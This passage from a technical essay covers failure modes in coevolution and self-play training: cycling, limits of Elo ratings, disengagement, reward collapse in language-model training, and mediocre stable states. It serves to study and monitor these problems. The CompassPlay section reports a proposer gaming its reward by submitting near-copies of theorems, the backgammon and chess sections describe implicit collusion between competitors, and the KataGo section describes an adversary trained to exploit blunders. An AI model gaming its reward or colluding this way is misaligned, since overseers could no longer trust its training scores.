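Nolfi and Floreano then questioned whether general strategies are worth having. They evolved new robots from scratch, each time against a single fixed opponent chosen from the best coevolved robots. In the first few versions of the experiment, the new robots always reached optimal or nearly optimal performance, even against opponents that could beat a wide range of others. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that in some tasks every general strategy has a simple, specialised counter, so a population may do best by cycling through simple strategies that it can easily change.

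That is a reasonable account of how a population survives, but it doesn't much help someone who wants one good robot at the end. The evidence is also narrow. The controllers had only 20 to 30 connections, so they may have been too simple for better general strategies. And when the team added light sensors and obstacles, predators evolved from scratch mostly failed against the coevolved prey, catching them less than 15 per cent of the time in eight of ten attempts.

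Richer conditions also reduced the cycling. When the prey had a camera too, both sides improved for longer. When the robots had to cope with five different arenas, the best run improved clearly, though the average rose only slightly and only for about 20 generations. Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that avoiding walls is useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden change of strategy that loses this ability is less likely to survive.

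A solver trained in a proposer-solver loop could forget skills in the same way. Under the reward used in *Absolute Zero*, the proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always gets right, so it has no incentive to keep setting tasks on a mastered skill. If the skill then decays, those tasks earn it reward again and the proposer may return to them. The solver's average success rate could stay level throughout.

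### What a single rating hides

Many developers of game-playing programs track progress with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player i has one number, rᵢ, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After a game, player i's rating changes by K(S − pᵢⱼ), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. A player therefore gains more for a surprising win than for an expected one.

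The Elo formula predicts the result of a match only from the difference between the two players' ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between paper and rock.

Ratings also depend on which versions play each other. In a hypothetical three-step loop, each new version beats its predecessor 80 per cent of the time. If every version plays every other, all the ratings are equal and the loop doesn't show up in them. But if each new version plays only its predecessor, an 80 per cent win rate implies a lead of 241 points. After three steps the run is back at its original player, now rated 722 points higher.

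Balduzzi and colleagues found a loop of this kind among Go programs. In 70 per cent of games, a version of AlphaGo that relied on a network for judging positions beat one that relied on a network for suggesting moves. The move-suggesting version beat a third program, Zen, in every game, but Zen beat the position-judging version in 60 per cent of games. Elo ratings fitted to the results of eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

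Duplicates can also distort Elo ratings, because an agent's rating goes up if the pool contains many copies of an opponent it beats. This matters in self-play, where the pool often consists of saved versions of one learner and neighbouring versions may be almost identical.

### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues show how to split a table of results into a transitive part, which can be calculated from ratings, and a cyclic part. They first convert each win probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for an even contest and positive for the favourite. A player's rating is the average of its row, counting the zero for playing itself. For any two players, the transitive part of their result is the difference between their ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

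Suppose A beats B 79 per cent of the time, B beats C 79 per cent of the time and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. Their ratings are then 0.3 for A, 0 for B and −0.3 for C.

| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| B against C | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C against A | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The ratings alone would give A a 65 per cent chance of beating C, but A usually loses. The cyclic column accounts for about 85 per cent of the sum of the squared entries. Elo can reproduce a set of probabilities exactly only if the log-odds around every loop of three sum to zero, and here they sum to 3.

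The same paper extends Elo by giving each player two more numbers, c and d, and adding cᵢdⱼ − dᵢcⱼ to the difference in ratings. For the eight Go programs, the extra term reduced the overall error from 0.85 to 0.35 and picked the right favourite in all three pairings above. Some improvement was to be expected, because each program has two extra numbers.

The cyclic part can be large even when the results contain no cycles. If A easily beats B, B easily beats C, and A narrowly beats C, the results are transitive, but the log-odds around the loop do not sum to zero. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a clear order of players but margins that are not additive. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proves that a related decomposition can break a fully transitive game into only cyclic pieces. The rating system matters as well. *Elo Ratings in the Presence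 of Intransitivity* (2024) cites earlier work in which different systems gave vastly different results on the same table.

It is safer to count actual loops as well. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) counts them using a matrix that has a 1 wherever the row player beats the column player. The diagonal of the matrix's cube gives the number of three-player loops through each player. But noise also produces loops. If three players are equally good, each pair plays once and no game is drawn, they form a loop a quarter of the time.

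### Do cycles fade as players improve?

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that strategies in games people enjoy are arranged like a spinning top, which would be good news for an overseer. Height is skill, and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The top is narrow because few strategies are excellent, and the bottom is narrow because few lose to everyone. In between, many strategies beat one another in loops.

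Part of the case is a proof that long cycles exist. The proof uses strategies that signal an identity number with their opening moves, look up which player is supposed to win, and then play to produce that result. If the opening leaves enough room for signalling while either player can still win, these strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go has room for a cycle of at least 2^1000. No sensible player would use these strategies, and the proof does not establish that real cycles are concentrated in the middle.

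For that, the researchers sampled about 1,000 players for each of several small board games, mostly by varying how far ahead a search program looks and the random seed it uses when it cannot see to the end. They found the mix of players that no other player beats, set its members aside as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. The layers were largest at middling skill. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in over 10,000 online games of Chinese chess between people, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in human games from two chess servers, both with layers and by counting three-player loops.

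The evidence from people is stronger than the evidence from programs, because the way Czarnecki and colleagues sampled their programs partly built in the result. In tic-tac-toe, a program that looks nine moves ahead searches the whole game, so its random seed no longer affects how it plays. Fifty such programs play identically, and the researchers removed duplicates, so the top of the sample was bound to be narrow. The researchers also examined 900 agents from AlphaStar, a system for the video game StarCraft II, but acknowledge that the shape there reflects how the agents were trained and not necessarily the game.

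Some games do not have this shape. In Blotto, where two players divide their units among several fields, the layers keep growing towards the top because good play means being unpredictable. A simplified form of poker looks similar. Czarnecki and colleagues set these aside as games made for study, not for fun. Training environments are not designed to be fun for people either, and one in which an attacker and a defender divide limited resources may have more in common with Blotto than with chess.

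Even if a task has the spinning-top shape, the overseer cannot tell how high up the run is, and finding the width of the widest layer would require searching the entire game. A run that starts with weak players has to pass through the widest part. One that starts from a capable pretrained model may begin above it, which gives some reason for optimism about language models, though none of these studies tested them. Strong players can also have odd weaknesses. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. The spinning-top claim is therefore a good reason to expect cycling early in a run, but it does not justify ending the checks later.

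### Signs of cycling during a run

Most of the signs need only saved versions and some spare computing:

- The newest version beats its predecessor but loses to one from much further back. Funes and Pujals treat it as a mark of failure if an early version keeps on beating later ones, however long the run continues. One such loss means little.
- The rating rises when each version plays only its predecessor but stays flat against a fixed panel of old versions.
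- Three-player loops survive a rematch. Fifty saved versions contain 19,600 groups of three, so some loops will appear by chance. Three equal players have only a one-in-eight chance of repeating the same loop in fresh games.
- Behaviour returns to where it was. For the robots, speed and distance were enough to show this.
- Scores fall on a fixed test of old skills while the training score holds steady. This suggests forgetting, especially if a little practice on those skills brings them back without harming newer ones.

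Evenly spaced checks can miss a cycle, as can sampling every tenth champion. In Nolfi and Floreano's best run, the prey took up fast driving at intervals of 37 and 40 generations, so an overseer who checked every 40 generations could have concluded that the prey had settled on one strategy. Checking at irregular intervals makes this mistake less likely.

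## Disengagement and loss of gradient

Disengagement occurs when one side becomes so strong that it wins every contest. All its members then have perfect scores and all their opponents have zero, so the program in effect chooses parents at random. In a cycling run, by contrast, selection still works, because some individuals do better than others and leave more offspring. Loss of gradient is the wider term for any absence of a usable learning signal, including when a language model always or never solves the tasks it trains on.

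### The game of high numbers

Watson and Pollack demonstrated disengagement with the simplest of their number games. Each individual is a whole number from 0 to 100, the higher number wins, and the goal is to evolve high numbers. According to Noble, they coevolved two populations of 25. When each individual played 15 members of the other population, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each played only one, the populations periodically disengaged and progress broke down.

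The number of opponents each individual plays matters because selection needs contests that some individuals win and others lose. Suppose one side has pulled so far ahead that only two of its 25 members are still beatable. An individual that plays one random opponent has an 8 per cent chance of meeting a beatable one, while an individual that plays 15 different opponents has an 85 per cent chance of meeting at least one.

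If the weaker side can't beat any current opponent, more contests won't separate its members by score. Cartlidge therefore distinguishes contingent disengagement, where individuals have the same score but would have scored differently against other current opponents, from full disengagement, where no choice of current opponents would separate them.

A disengaged population also gets worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, warn that near-optimal populations are likely to degenerate because they drift at random. In the number game, each number is the count of ones in a 100-bit string, and a mutation gives a bit a random new value. In a string with 90 ones, a mutation is nine times as likely to remove a one as to add one. Without selection against these losses, the population drifts back towards 50 ones.

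### How success removes the useful opponents

When disengagement is near, ordinary selection makes it more likely. Suppose most parasites beat every host, and a few still lose to the best hosts. Only contests against those few show which hosts are better. But those parasites also have the lowest scores in their own population, so they leave the fewest offspring and become rarer in the next generation.

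Disengagement is most likely when one side has the easier job. For example, it is easier, at least at first, to write a list that a poor sorting network fails to sort than to design a good network. Cartlidge built this imbalance into the number game by biasing mutation in the parasites' favour. A mutated bit became a one 75 per cent of the time in parasites and 50 per cent of the time in hosts. Each individual played five opponents.

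In a typical run, the populations disengaged around generation 150, re-engaged by chance about 25 generations later, and disengaged again from about generation 250 to 500. Each time, the parasites drifted towards 75 and the hosts towards 50. When Cartlidge raised the parasites' figure to 90 per cent, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and did not re-engage, because drift kept the parasites at 90 and the hosts at 50.

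He also evolved hosts against random numbers, which amounts to ordinary evolution with random tests. Those hosts stayed at around 60, so disengaged coevolution, at around 50, did worse than no coevolution.

### Paying parasites to lose sometimes

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, borrows from disease. When the Australian authorities released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. It later became milder, because a strain that kills its host too quickly has less time to spread. In the algorithm, a parasite's fitness no longer rises with every win:

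f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here x is the parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation, and λ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. The formula equals 1 − (1 − x/λ)², which peaks at 1 when x equals λ and falls on either side.

| Wins, relative to the best parasite | Fitness at λ = 1 | Fitness at λ = 0.75 | Fitness at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
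| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

With λ = 1, parasites rank the same as in ordinary coevolution. With λ = 0.75, the highest fitness goes to a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the most successful one. If the most successful parasite wins 40 per cent of its contests, for example, the target is 30 per cent.

In the unbalanced number game, λ = 0.75 kept the populations engaged throughout typical runs, even when the parasites' figure was 90 per cent. But milder parasites set easier tests. To measure this effect, Cartlidge had a single population play against itself, so it could not fall behind its opponents. Over 30 runs, the average number of ones was 99.1 with λ = 1, 94.8 with λ = 0.75 and 75.1 with λ = 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest λ that still prevents disengagement.

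Reduced virulence does not help populations that have already separated. If every parasite wins every contest, every x is 1 and all parasites get the same fitness, whatever λ is. Cartlidge started populations apart and found that λ made no difference to how long they took to meet, but mattered once they had met. The first parasite to lose a contest is the most likely to reproduce with a lower λ but the least likely with λ = 1, so with λ = 1 the populations tend to separate again at once.

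Cartlidge also tested the method on sorting networks for 13 items, with 30 runs per setting. In populations of 25, both lower values of λ clearly beat λ = 1, and the gap narrowed as he increased the population to 225. With λ = 1, coevolution did no better than random test lists until the population reached 100. When hosts met only parasites from the same spot on a grid, as in Hillis's experiment, the lower values did better at every population size. Cartlidge thinks local parasites specialise in the flaws of the hosts around them. He calls the results suggestive rather than conclusive, but they rest on many more runs than Hillis reported.

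### Later remedies and their costs

With reduced virulence, λ is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how unbalanced a task is, and the balance may change during a run. Cartlidge first tried adjusting λ according to the spread of scores. If the population contains c of the C possible scores, its engagement is (c − 1)/(C − 1). For example, an individual that plays five opponents, with draws allowed, can get 11 different scores, so a population containing 8 of them has an engagement of 0.7. Setting λ to this value, with a minimum of 0.5, produced an average of 99.2 in the single-population test, as good as λ = 1, and very little disengagement in the unbalanced game.

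*Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) uses a learning rule to adjust λ continuously and reports better efficiency than fixed virulence on sorting networks and maze navigation. The rule raises λ when the population's average score is below a target of 0.56 and lowers it when the average is above. This removes the need to choose λ, but the rule has three settings of its own.

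Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, propose a method with no parameters to tune. Whenever the gap δ between the two populations' average scores grows, the method replaces the best k individuals of the leading population with copies of its worst k, and the worst k of the trailing population with copies of its best k. In populations of n individuals, k is nδ^(1/δ), rounded up, so with 25 individuals and a gap of 0.5, k is 7. If the gap reaches 1, k equals n and nothing changes, so this method cannot re-engage fully disengaged populations either.

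They compared it with the adaptive rule for λ on 50 combinations of mutation bias in the number game, with 50 runs of 1,000 generations per combination. Substitution kept the populations engaged in all 50 runs for 38 combinations, while the adaptive rule did so for 12. The comparison somewhat favours substitution, because researchers had tuned the adaptive rule for shorter runs and a narrower range of biases. Both methods found the optimum about equally often, and the adaptive rule got closer to it when the imbalance was large.

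The drawback of substitution is that it periodically removes the strongest individuals. In one run, a parasite far ahead of the others raised the gap to 0.81, and the program replaced the six fittest of the 25 parasites with the six worst. A population can easily regain a lost lead in the number game, but it might not regain a rare skill in a harder task. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge tested only the number game and acknowledge that the swings could cause sudden disengagement in other tasks.

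In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon instead change what counts as a win. Their algorithm sets random individuals against each other and removes any that have lost N times. The obvious two-population version consistently led to severe disengagement. They fixed this by having two members of the same population face the same opponent and counting the one with the better score as the winner, even if both lost to the opponent. Each comparison needs only one new contest because it reuses the result of the previous one.

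However, this works only with graded scores, because two losers still tie if the only results are win and lose. Somebody also has to decide what counts as losing less badly, which brings back part of the work of writing a fitness formula. Even then, a narrower loss is not always a step towards a win.

### Identical rewards in language-model training

Many current training methods for language models can fail in the same way. In group-relative training, the model attempts one task several times, and the procedure compares each attempt with the others. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages it, is

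Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two correct attempts each have an advantage of 1.73, and the six wrong ones each have an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

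Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, call this reward collapse. If the solver has probability p of solving the task and makes G independent attempts, collapse has probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts:

| Probability of solving the task | Chance that the group is uninformative |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 66% |
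| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% |

An average success rate can hide a loss of gradient. If the solver has a 50 per cent chance of success on every task, it averages 50 per cent and almost every group is informative. If it has a 99 per cent chance on half the tasks and a 1 per cent chance on the rest, the average is the same, but 92 per cent of groups are uninformative.

Larger groups of attempts reduce the risk of collapse, but Liu and colleagues show that the group size needed to keep that risk fixed grows in proportion to 1/p as p, the chance of success per attempt, approaches zero. If that chance is 1 per cent, a group needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of including at least one correct answer.

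In evolution, mutation keeps changing a disengaged population, but an uninformative group does not change the model's parameters, so the direct loss is computing time. The model may still forget skills because of updates from other tasks.

The self-play system in *Absolute Zero* compares each answer with answers to other tasks of the same type, rather than with other attempts at the same task, so a correct answer to an easy task can still get a positive advantage. But if the solver always gets a task right, this advantage adds no information, because the updates from that task are noise that averages out to zero.

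A common remedy is partial credit, which serves the same purpose as Miconi and Channon's graded scores. In Liu and colleagues' system, the proposer first carries out a task in a simulated household or set of apps and saves some intermediate states as checkpoints. A solver that fails the task gets a reward equal to the share of checkpoints it reached. Near the end of training on the apps, about 22 per cent of attempts received no reward, against 39 per cent without checkpoints. The solver completed 59.7 per cent of test tasks, against 45.8 per cent without checkpoints, although the tasks differed between the two conditions as well as the rewards.

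*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses partial credit for the same purpose. The model turns written planning problems into equations and code, and a faulty set of equations receives a credit of 0.05 to 0.20, depending on which check it fails.

Partial credit makes rewards differ, but it can also give a failed attempt full reward. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, an attempt that reaches every checkpoint but fails the task earns 1, the same as a success. An overseer should therefore log full successes separately from the reward.

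### Choosing tasks of useful difficulty

A proposer can avoid many uninformative groups by writing tasks that the solver sometimes gets right. The simplest way to encourage this is to reward tasks for being close to a target solve rate. Liu and colleagues' difficulty reward is 1 − |2p̂ − 1|, where p̂ is the solver's measured success rate. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds.

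*Absolute Zero* gives the proposer a reward of 1 − r̄ for tasks that the solver sometimes gets right, where r̄ is the solver's average success rate over n attempts, and zero for tasks it always or never gets right. This favours harder tasks, and how much harder depends on n. For a task with true success probability p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n, which peaks at p = 0.26 with eight attempts and at p = 0.06 with 64. Increasing the number of attempts to estimate the success rate more accurately would therefore also push the proposer towards much harder tasks.

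Learnability is p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail result, and is highest at p = 0.5. It equals half the chance that two attempts at the task have different results, so it is closely related to the chance of an informative group.

Both measures can give high scores to tasks on which the solver is only guessing. Suppose the proposer generates a task that requires telling whether a scrambled number is odd or even, and the solver can't work it out. The solver guesses, succeeds half the time and never improves, but the task keeps a perfect difficulty score and maximum learnability throughout the run.

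Regret is the gap between the learner's result and the best possible result on the same task. It excludes impossible tasks, because nobody could do better on them. The best possible result is usually unknown, so PAIRED, introduced by Michael Dennis and colleagues in 2020, trains a second learner and rewards the task generator when the second learner does better than the first. A 1998 evolutionary scheme by Ficici and Pollack, which Cartlidge describes, was a precursor. It rewarded tests that were easy for a friendly population and hard for a hostile one.

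Comparing two learners underestimates regret when they share a weakness. If both fail a solvable task, the estimated regret is zero, and the generator gets no reward for setting that task again. A positive estimate can also mislead, because the second learner may have an odd trick that the first doesn't need to learn.

### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

Two tasks that the solver gets right half the time may exercise different skills, so even an accurate measure of difficulty does not capture what a task teaches. *CompassPlay* (September 2026) therefore rewards the proposer for tasks that should improve the solver on a chosen set of reference problems.

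For each task, the method takes a verified solution and computes a gradient, g, which describes how the error on that solution changes with each of the solver's parameters. It computes another gradient, g_ref, for the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the error on the reference problems by about η(g · g_ref). Rewarding this product would favour tasks just for having large gradients, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between g and g_ref. The cosine is 1 if training on the task would move the parameters in the direction that most reduces error on the reference problems, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

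The main experiment used a seven-billion-parameter coding model and 32 mathematics problems with solutions as the reference. The proposer still wrote only coding tasks and never saw the reference problems. Over three runs of each method, the new reward produced average scores of 58.4 on coding benchmarks and 50.4 on mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 under *Absolute Zero*'s difficulty reward. The mathematics gain is less certain than the coding one because the mathematics scores under the new reward had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, which is larger than the gain.

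Computing the gradients raised the time per step from 163 to 222 seconds. After each method had used 69 hours of GPU time, the lead was about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. A single run that didn't train the proposer scored 48.0 on mathematics, about the same as training with the difficulty reward. One run is weak evidence, but it is a reason to check whether rewarding the proposer for difficulty improves results.

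A second experiment, on proofs in the formal language Lean, shows that this reward can encourage copying. The proposer was shown a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a related one. The solver's proof of the original was the reference, and the easiest way to match its gradient was to copy the theorem. By iteration 75, near-copies made up 96 per cent of the proposals eligible for reward, and an audit found that many had only changed names. The solver proved each of these proposals on some attempts but not others, so success rates would not have revealed the copying.

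Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original kept the copying below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 onwards. The corrected method needed 40 per cent less computing to reach the number of theorems that the difficulty reward had reached after 150 iterations. By iteration 150, though, the totals were almost equal, at 2,031 and 2,010 out of 3,323, and each method was run only once.

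*CompassPlay* keeps the difficulty filter. It gives the alignment reward only to tasks that the solver solves on some attempts but not others, so it helps to choose among usable tasks but doesn't help when there are none.

### What to log

The necessary numbers are nearly free, because the training program already computes the scores:

- **The share of groups with identical rewards.** Count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. More all-correct groups mean that the tasks have become too easy, and more all-wrong groups mean that they have become too hard or are faulty. The share of failed attempts is no substitute. If 39 per cent of attempts fail, 2 per cent of groups of eight are uninformative when all tasks are equally hard, but all of them are when the solver always fails some tasks and always solves the rest.
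- **The full distribution of success rates.** A pile-up at both ends is a warning even if the average is one half. The number of new tasks that pass the gate belongs beside it, since a proposer can also run out of usable tasks.
- **The spread of scores within each population.** Cartlidge's share of possible scores is easier to interpret than a standard deviation, which has no fixed maximum and can look healthy when the population has split into two clusters.
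- **The gap between the two populations' average scores.** A growing gap is an early warning. A small gap is not proof of health, because two populations of identical individuals that always draw have no gap and no selection either.
- **Results against opponents outside the usual sample.** If individuals with equal scores get different results in these extra contests, the disengagement is contingent and more opponents per individual should help.
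- **A fixed reference test.** It shows whether perfect scores come from good networks or feeble opponents. Once every saved version passes it, it has disengaged from the run too, much as a monitor can when the system it watches outgrows it.

The timing of a response matters more than the choice of remedy. Cartlidge repeated one of his unbalanced runs with the same random numbers, but lowered λ to 0.75 at generation 250, just before the populations had separated for the second time in the original run. This prevented the second separation. In another run he made the same change after the populations had separated, and it had no effect. If full disengagement appears in the logs, it is therefore better to restart from versions saved before the separation, with milder opponents, than to change the reward and wait.

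## Mediocre stable states and over-specialisation

In a mediocre stable state, competitors stop improving while they are still poor at the task. They remain evenly matched, with wins and losses on both sides, so the scores don't show the failure as they do with disengagement.

Authors use the term "mediocre stable state" in two ways. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) mean a poor equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing what it does. In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) mean a cycle in which the populations repeatedly adopt the same few solutions. Here the term has the first meaning, and the second counts as cycling.

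A mediocre stable state resembles a local optimum, where every small change lowers a fixed score regardless of who else is in the population. In a mediocre stable state, however, small changes fail because of what the opponent currently does, and the same change might help immediately against a different opponent.

### Contests that suit both sides

Pollack and Blair describe learning as a game between a teacher, who tries to expose the student's weaknesses, and a student, who tries to avoid correction. In self-play, one learner plays both roles. A student about as able as its teacher can avoid correction by narrowing the contest, for example by playing for draws or always playing the same style of game.

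Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, explain how the narrowing sustains itself. Suppose the positions in a game fall into two regions, X and Y. If one player steers games into X, its opponent gains by specialising in X. The opponent then prefers to steer games into X too, which rewards the first player for specialising there. This can happen without either player intending to collude.

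An invented example shows why a mediocre stable state is hard to leave. Two chess players have trained mostly on blocked positions, where the pawns are locked together. Each has a skill of 8 in blocked positions and 2 in open ones, while an all-rounder would have 6 in both. Ignoring draws, a player's chance of winning is their skill divided by the sum of both players' skills. A match has two games, and each player chooses the type of position in one of them. Opening the position takes a move, which lowers that player's skill by one point for the game.

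The table gives a newcomer's chances against an established specialist that always keeps its own game blocked.

| Newcomer | Rival's choice of game | Newcomer's choice of game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, keeps it blocked | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Specialist, opens it | 50% | 33% | 42% |
| All-rounder, keeps it blocked | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| All-rounder, opens it | 43% | 71% | 57% |

A newcomer gains only if it both learns open positions and steers towards them, because either change alone lowers its score. If each change appears independently in one newcomer in a hundred, both appear together in one in ten thousand. All-rounders score lower only because the rival never opens the position. If it did, an all-rounder that kept its own game blocked would win 64 per cent straight away.

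The training score stays at 50 per cent throughout. Against an outside opponent with a skill of 5 in both types of position, the specialist would win 45 per cent of games and the all-rounder 55 per cent, if the games were split equally between the two types.

Pollack and Blair call mediocre stable states Nash equilibria of the game between teacher and student, but the term can mislead. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent. The chess specialist does lose to some opponents, so it is safe only from the newcomers that the search is likely to produce.

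A true equilibrium can be poor if the rewards do not set the two sides against each other. In Pollack and Blair's example, a student answers every question correctly and gives the teacher a good evaluation for not asking harder ones.

Cartlidge gives another example, in which two populations of chess players throw every game they play as Black, so that everyone wins half the time. This arrangement is fragile because a newcomer that never threw a game would win all its games as White and about half as Black, or 75 per cent overall. The arrangement can last only if players stop throwing games to opponents who do not throw games in return.

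Collusion can also occur within one population. Cartlidge imagines one population that generates coin tosses and another that predicts them. If half the predictors always call heads and half always call tails, each is right half the time against fair generators, as often as a predictor that guesses at random. But a generator that could identify the predictor it faced could beat it every time. In a simple matching game, Cartlidge and Bullock found that reduced virulence, which stops rewarding opponents for winning as often as possible, could make such halts in progress less likely.

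*Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning* (Ficici and Pollack, 1998) studies a related game in which some programs generate strings of symbols and others predict them. A generator rewarded only for being predictable can repeat one symbol forever, while one rewarded only for being unpredictable gains from strings too irregular for any predictor to learn from. The paper's scheme with a friendly and a hostile population, described earlier, was meant to keep generators away from both extremes.

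### Why backgammon escaped

Pollack and Blair wanted to explain why their simple method of playing a champion network against mutated challengers had worked in backgammon, when self-play had disappointed in many other games.

In the early runs, the champion's win rate against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program, rose from zero to about 33 per cent in 20,000 generations and then stalled. A challenger needed to win only three games out of four, and Pollack and Blair suspected that the stall came from lucky challengers making the champion drift, not from collusion. They raised the requirement to five out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000, and the champion reached 40 per cent by generation 100,000.

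They repeated the run ten times with the same timetable, and only one run produced a competitive player. In the other nine, they had made the requirement stricter too early, when successful challengers were still rare. They then raised it only when challengers succeeded more than 15 per cent of the time, and all ten runs produced competitive players. A plateau can therefore come from the rule for accepting challengers, which is much easier to fix than a mediocre stable state.

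Pollack and Blair suggest that backgammon discourages collusion. The game has no draws to play for. The dice keep taking the game into new positions, and almost any position can eventually follow any other, so players struggle to confine the game to a familiar region. Throwing a game is also difficult, because the dice can reverse an early disadvantage. When the final network played itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15 and 85 per cent while the opposing pieces could still hit each other.

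This is a good explanation, but the experiments do not isolate it, because Pollack and Blair did not try a version of backgammon with draws or one in which early mistakes were decisive. They also found loops among their champions. The player from generation 45,000 beat the one from 70,000, which beat the one from 85,000, which beat the one from 45,000. They suggest that such instability might even help by preventing a small group of mediocre champions from keeping the lead.

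### Winning by being good at one thing

In over-specialisation, competitors keep improving, but only at what currently wins. Cartlidge's example is a population of tennis players who discover that their opponents react slowly. The players respond by hitting the ball harder and harder, and neglect agility, accuracy and stamina.

Noble describes a game that Watson and Pollack designed to produce over-specialisation. Each player is a list of ten numbers, and the objective is to have a 10 in every place. Two players compete on the number where they differ most, and the higher number wins. (In the version that produced loops, they competed where they differed least.) The populations specialised in a few numbers at a time, and no true generalist evolved.

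A specialist with one 10 and nine 2s totals 28, and an all-rounder with ten 5s totals 50. The specialist still wins, 10 to 5, because the two differ most on its best number. If the all-rounder raises its other nine numbers to 6, its total rises to 59 and it still loses.

Once everybody has a 10 in that place, another number decides the contest. Suppose two players differ by 4 on the second number. If one of them slips from 10 to 8 on the first, the result doesn't change, because the second number still decides the contest. The old skill can decay while the population acquires a new one.

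Unlike rock-paper-scissors, this game has a perfect player, a list of ten 10s, which never loses. The problem is therefore entirely in how contests reward the steps towards it. A proposer-solver loop could have the same problem if success on one type of task earned most of the reward.

### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

Strong players can be brittle too. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

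Researchers trained an adversary to play against KataGo, rewarding it for winning and keeping KataGo's parameters fixed so that KataGo could not adapt. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It practised against weaker versions of KataGo before stronger ones. After training, it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

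The adversary won by leading KataGo into an unusual kind of position where KataGo made serious blunders. Its play was otherwise weak, and amateurs could beat it. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. These results form another loop, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the adversary.

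Self-play had made KataGo far stronger by objective measures, so it was clearly not in a mediocre stable state. Self-play still left a weakness, probably because opponents trying to play well in the ordinary way rarely created the positions that would have exposed it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions of the dangerous kind to its training. A new adversary still won 91 per cent of games.
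- The researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn over several rounds. A new adversary won 81 per cent against the final defender.
- They trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. A new adversary won 78 per cent.

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, so a test with only those attacks would have made them look successful. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original, which suggests that the defenders had learned particular examples but not how to judge such positions in general.

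No defence tested in 2024 withstood a newly trained adversary. The win rates apply only to particular networks of that time, so measuring the robustness of a later KataGo network requires training a new adversary against it.

### What counts as finished

Whether a run is stuck depends on the solution concept, the rule that specifies which strategies, or sets of strategies, count as solutions. A small table from Noble's slides shows how much the choice of concept matters. It gives each row strategy's payoff against each column strategy.

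| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.25 |
| C | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Three common solution concepts give three answers:

- **Best average score.** The solution is A, because it has the highest average against all four strategies.
- **Nash equilibrium.** The solution is D, which never loses. (Mixing in C up to a quarter of the time is also safe.) A fails because D beats it.
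- **Pareto front.** This is the set of strategies that no other strategy matches everywhere and beats somewhere. It contains both A and D. B drops out because A does at least as well against every opponent, and C drops out because D does.

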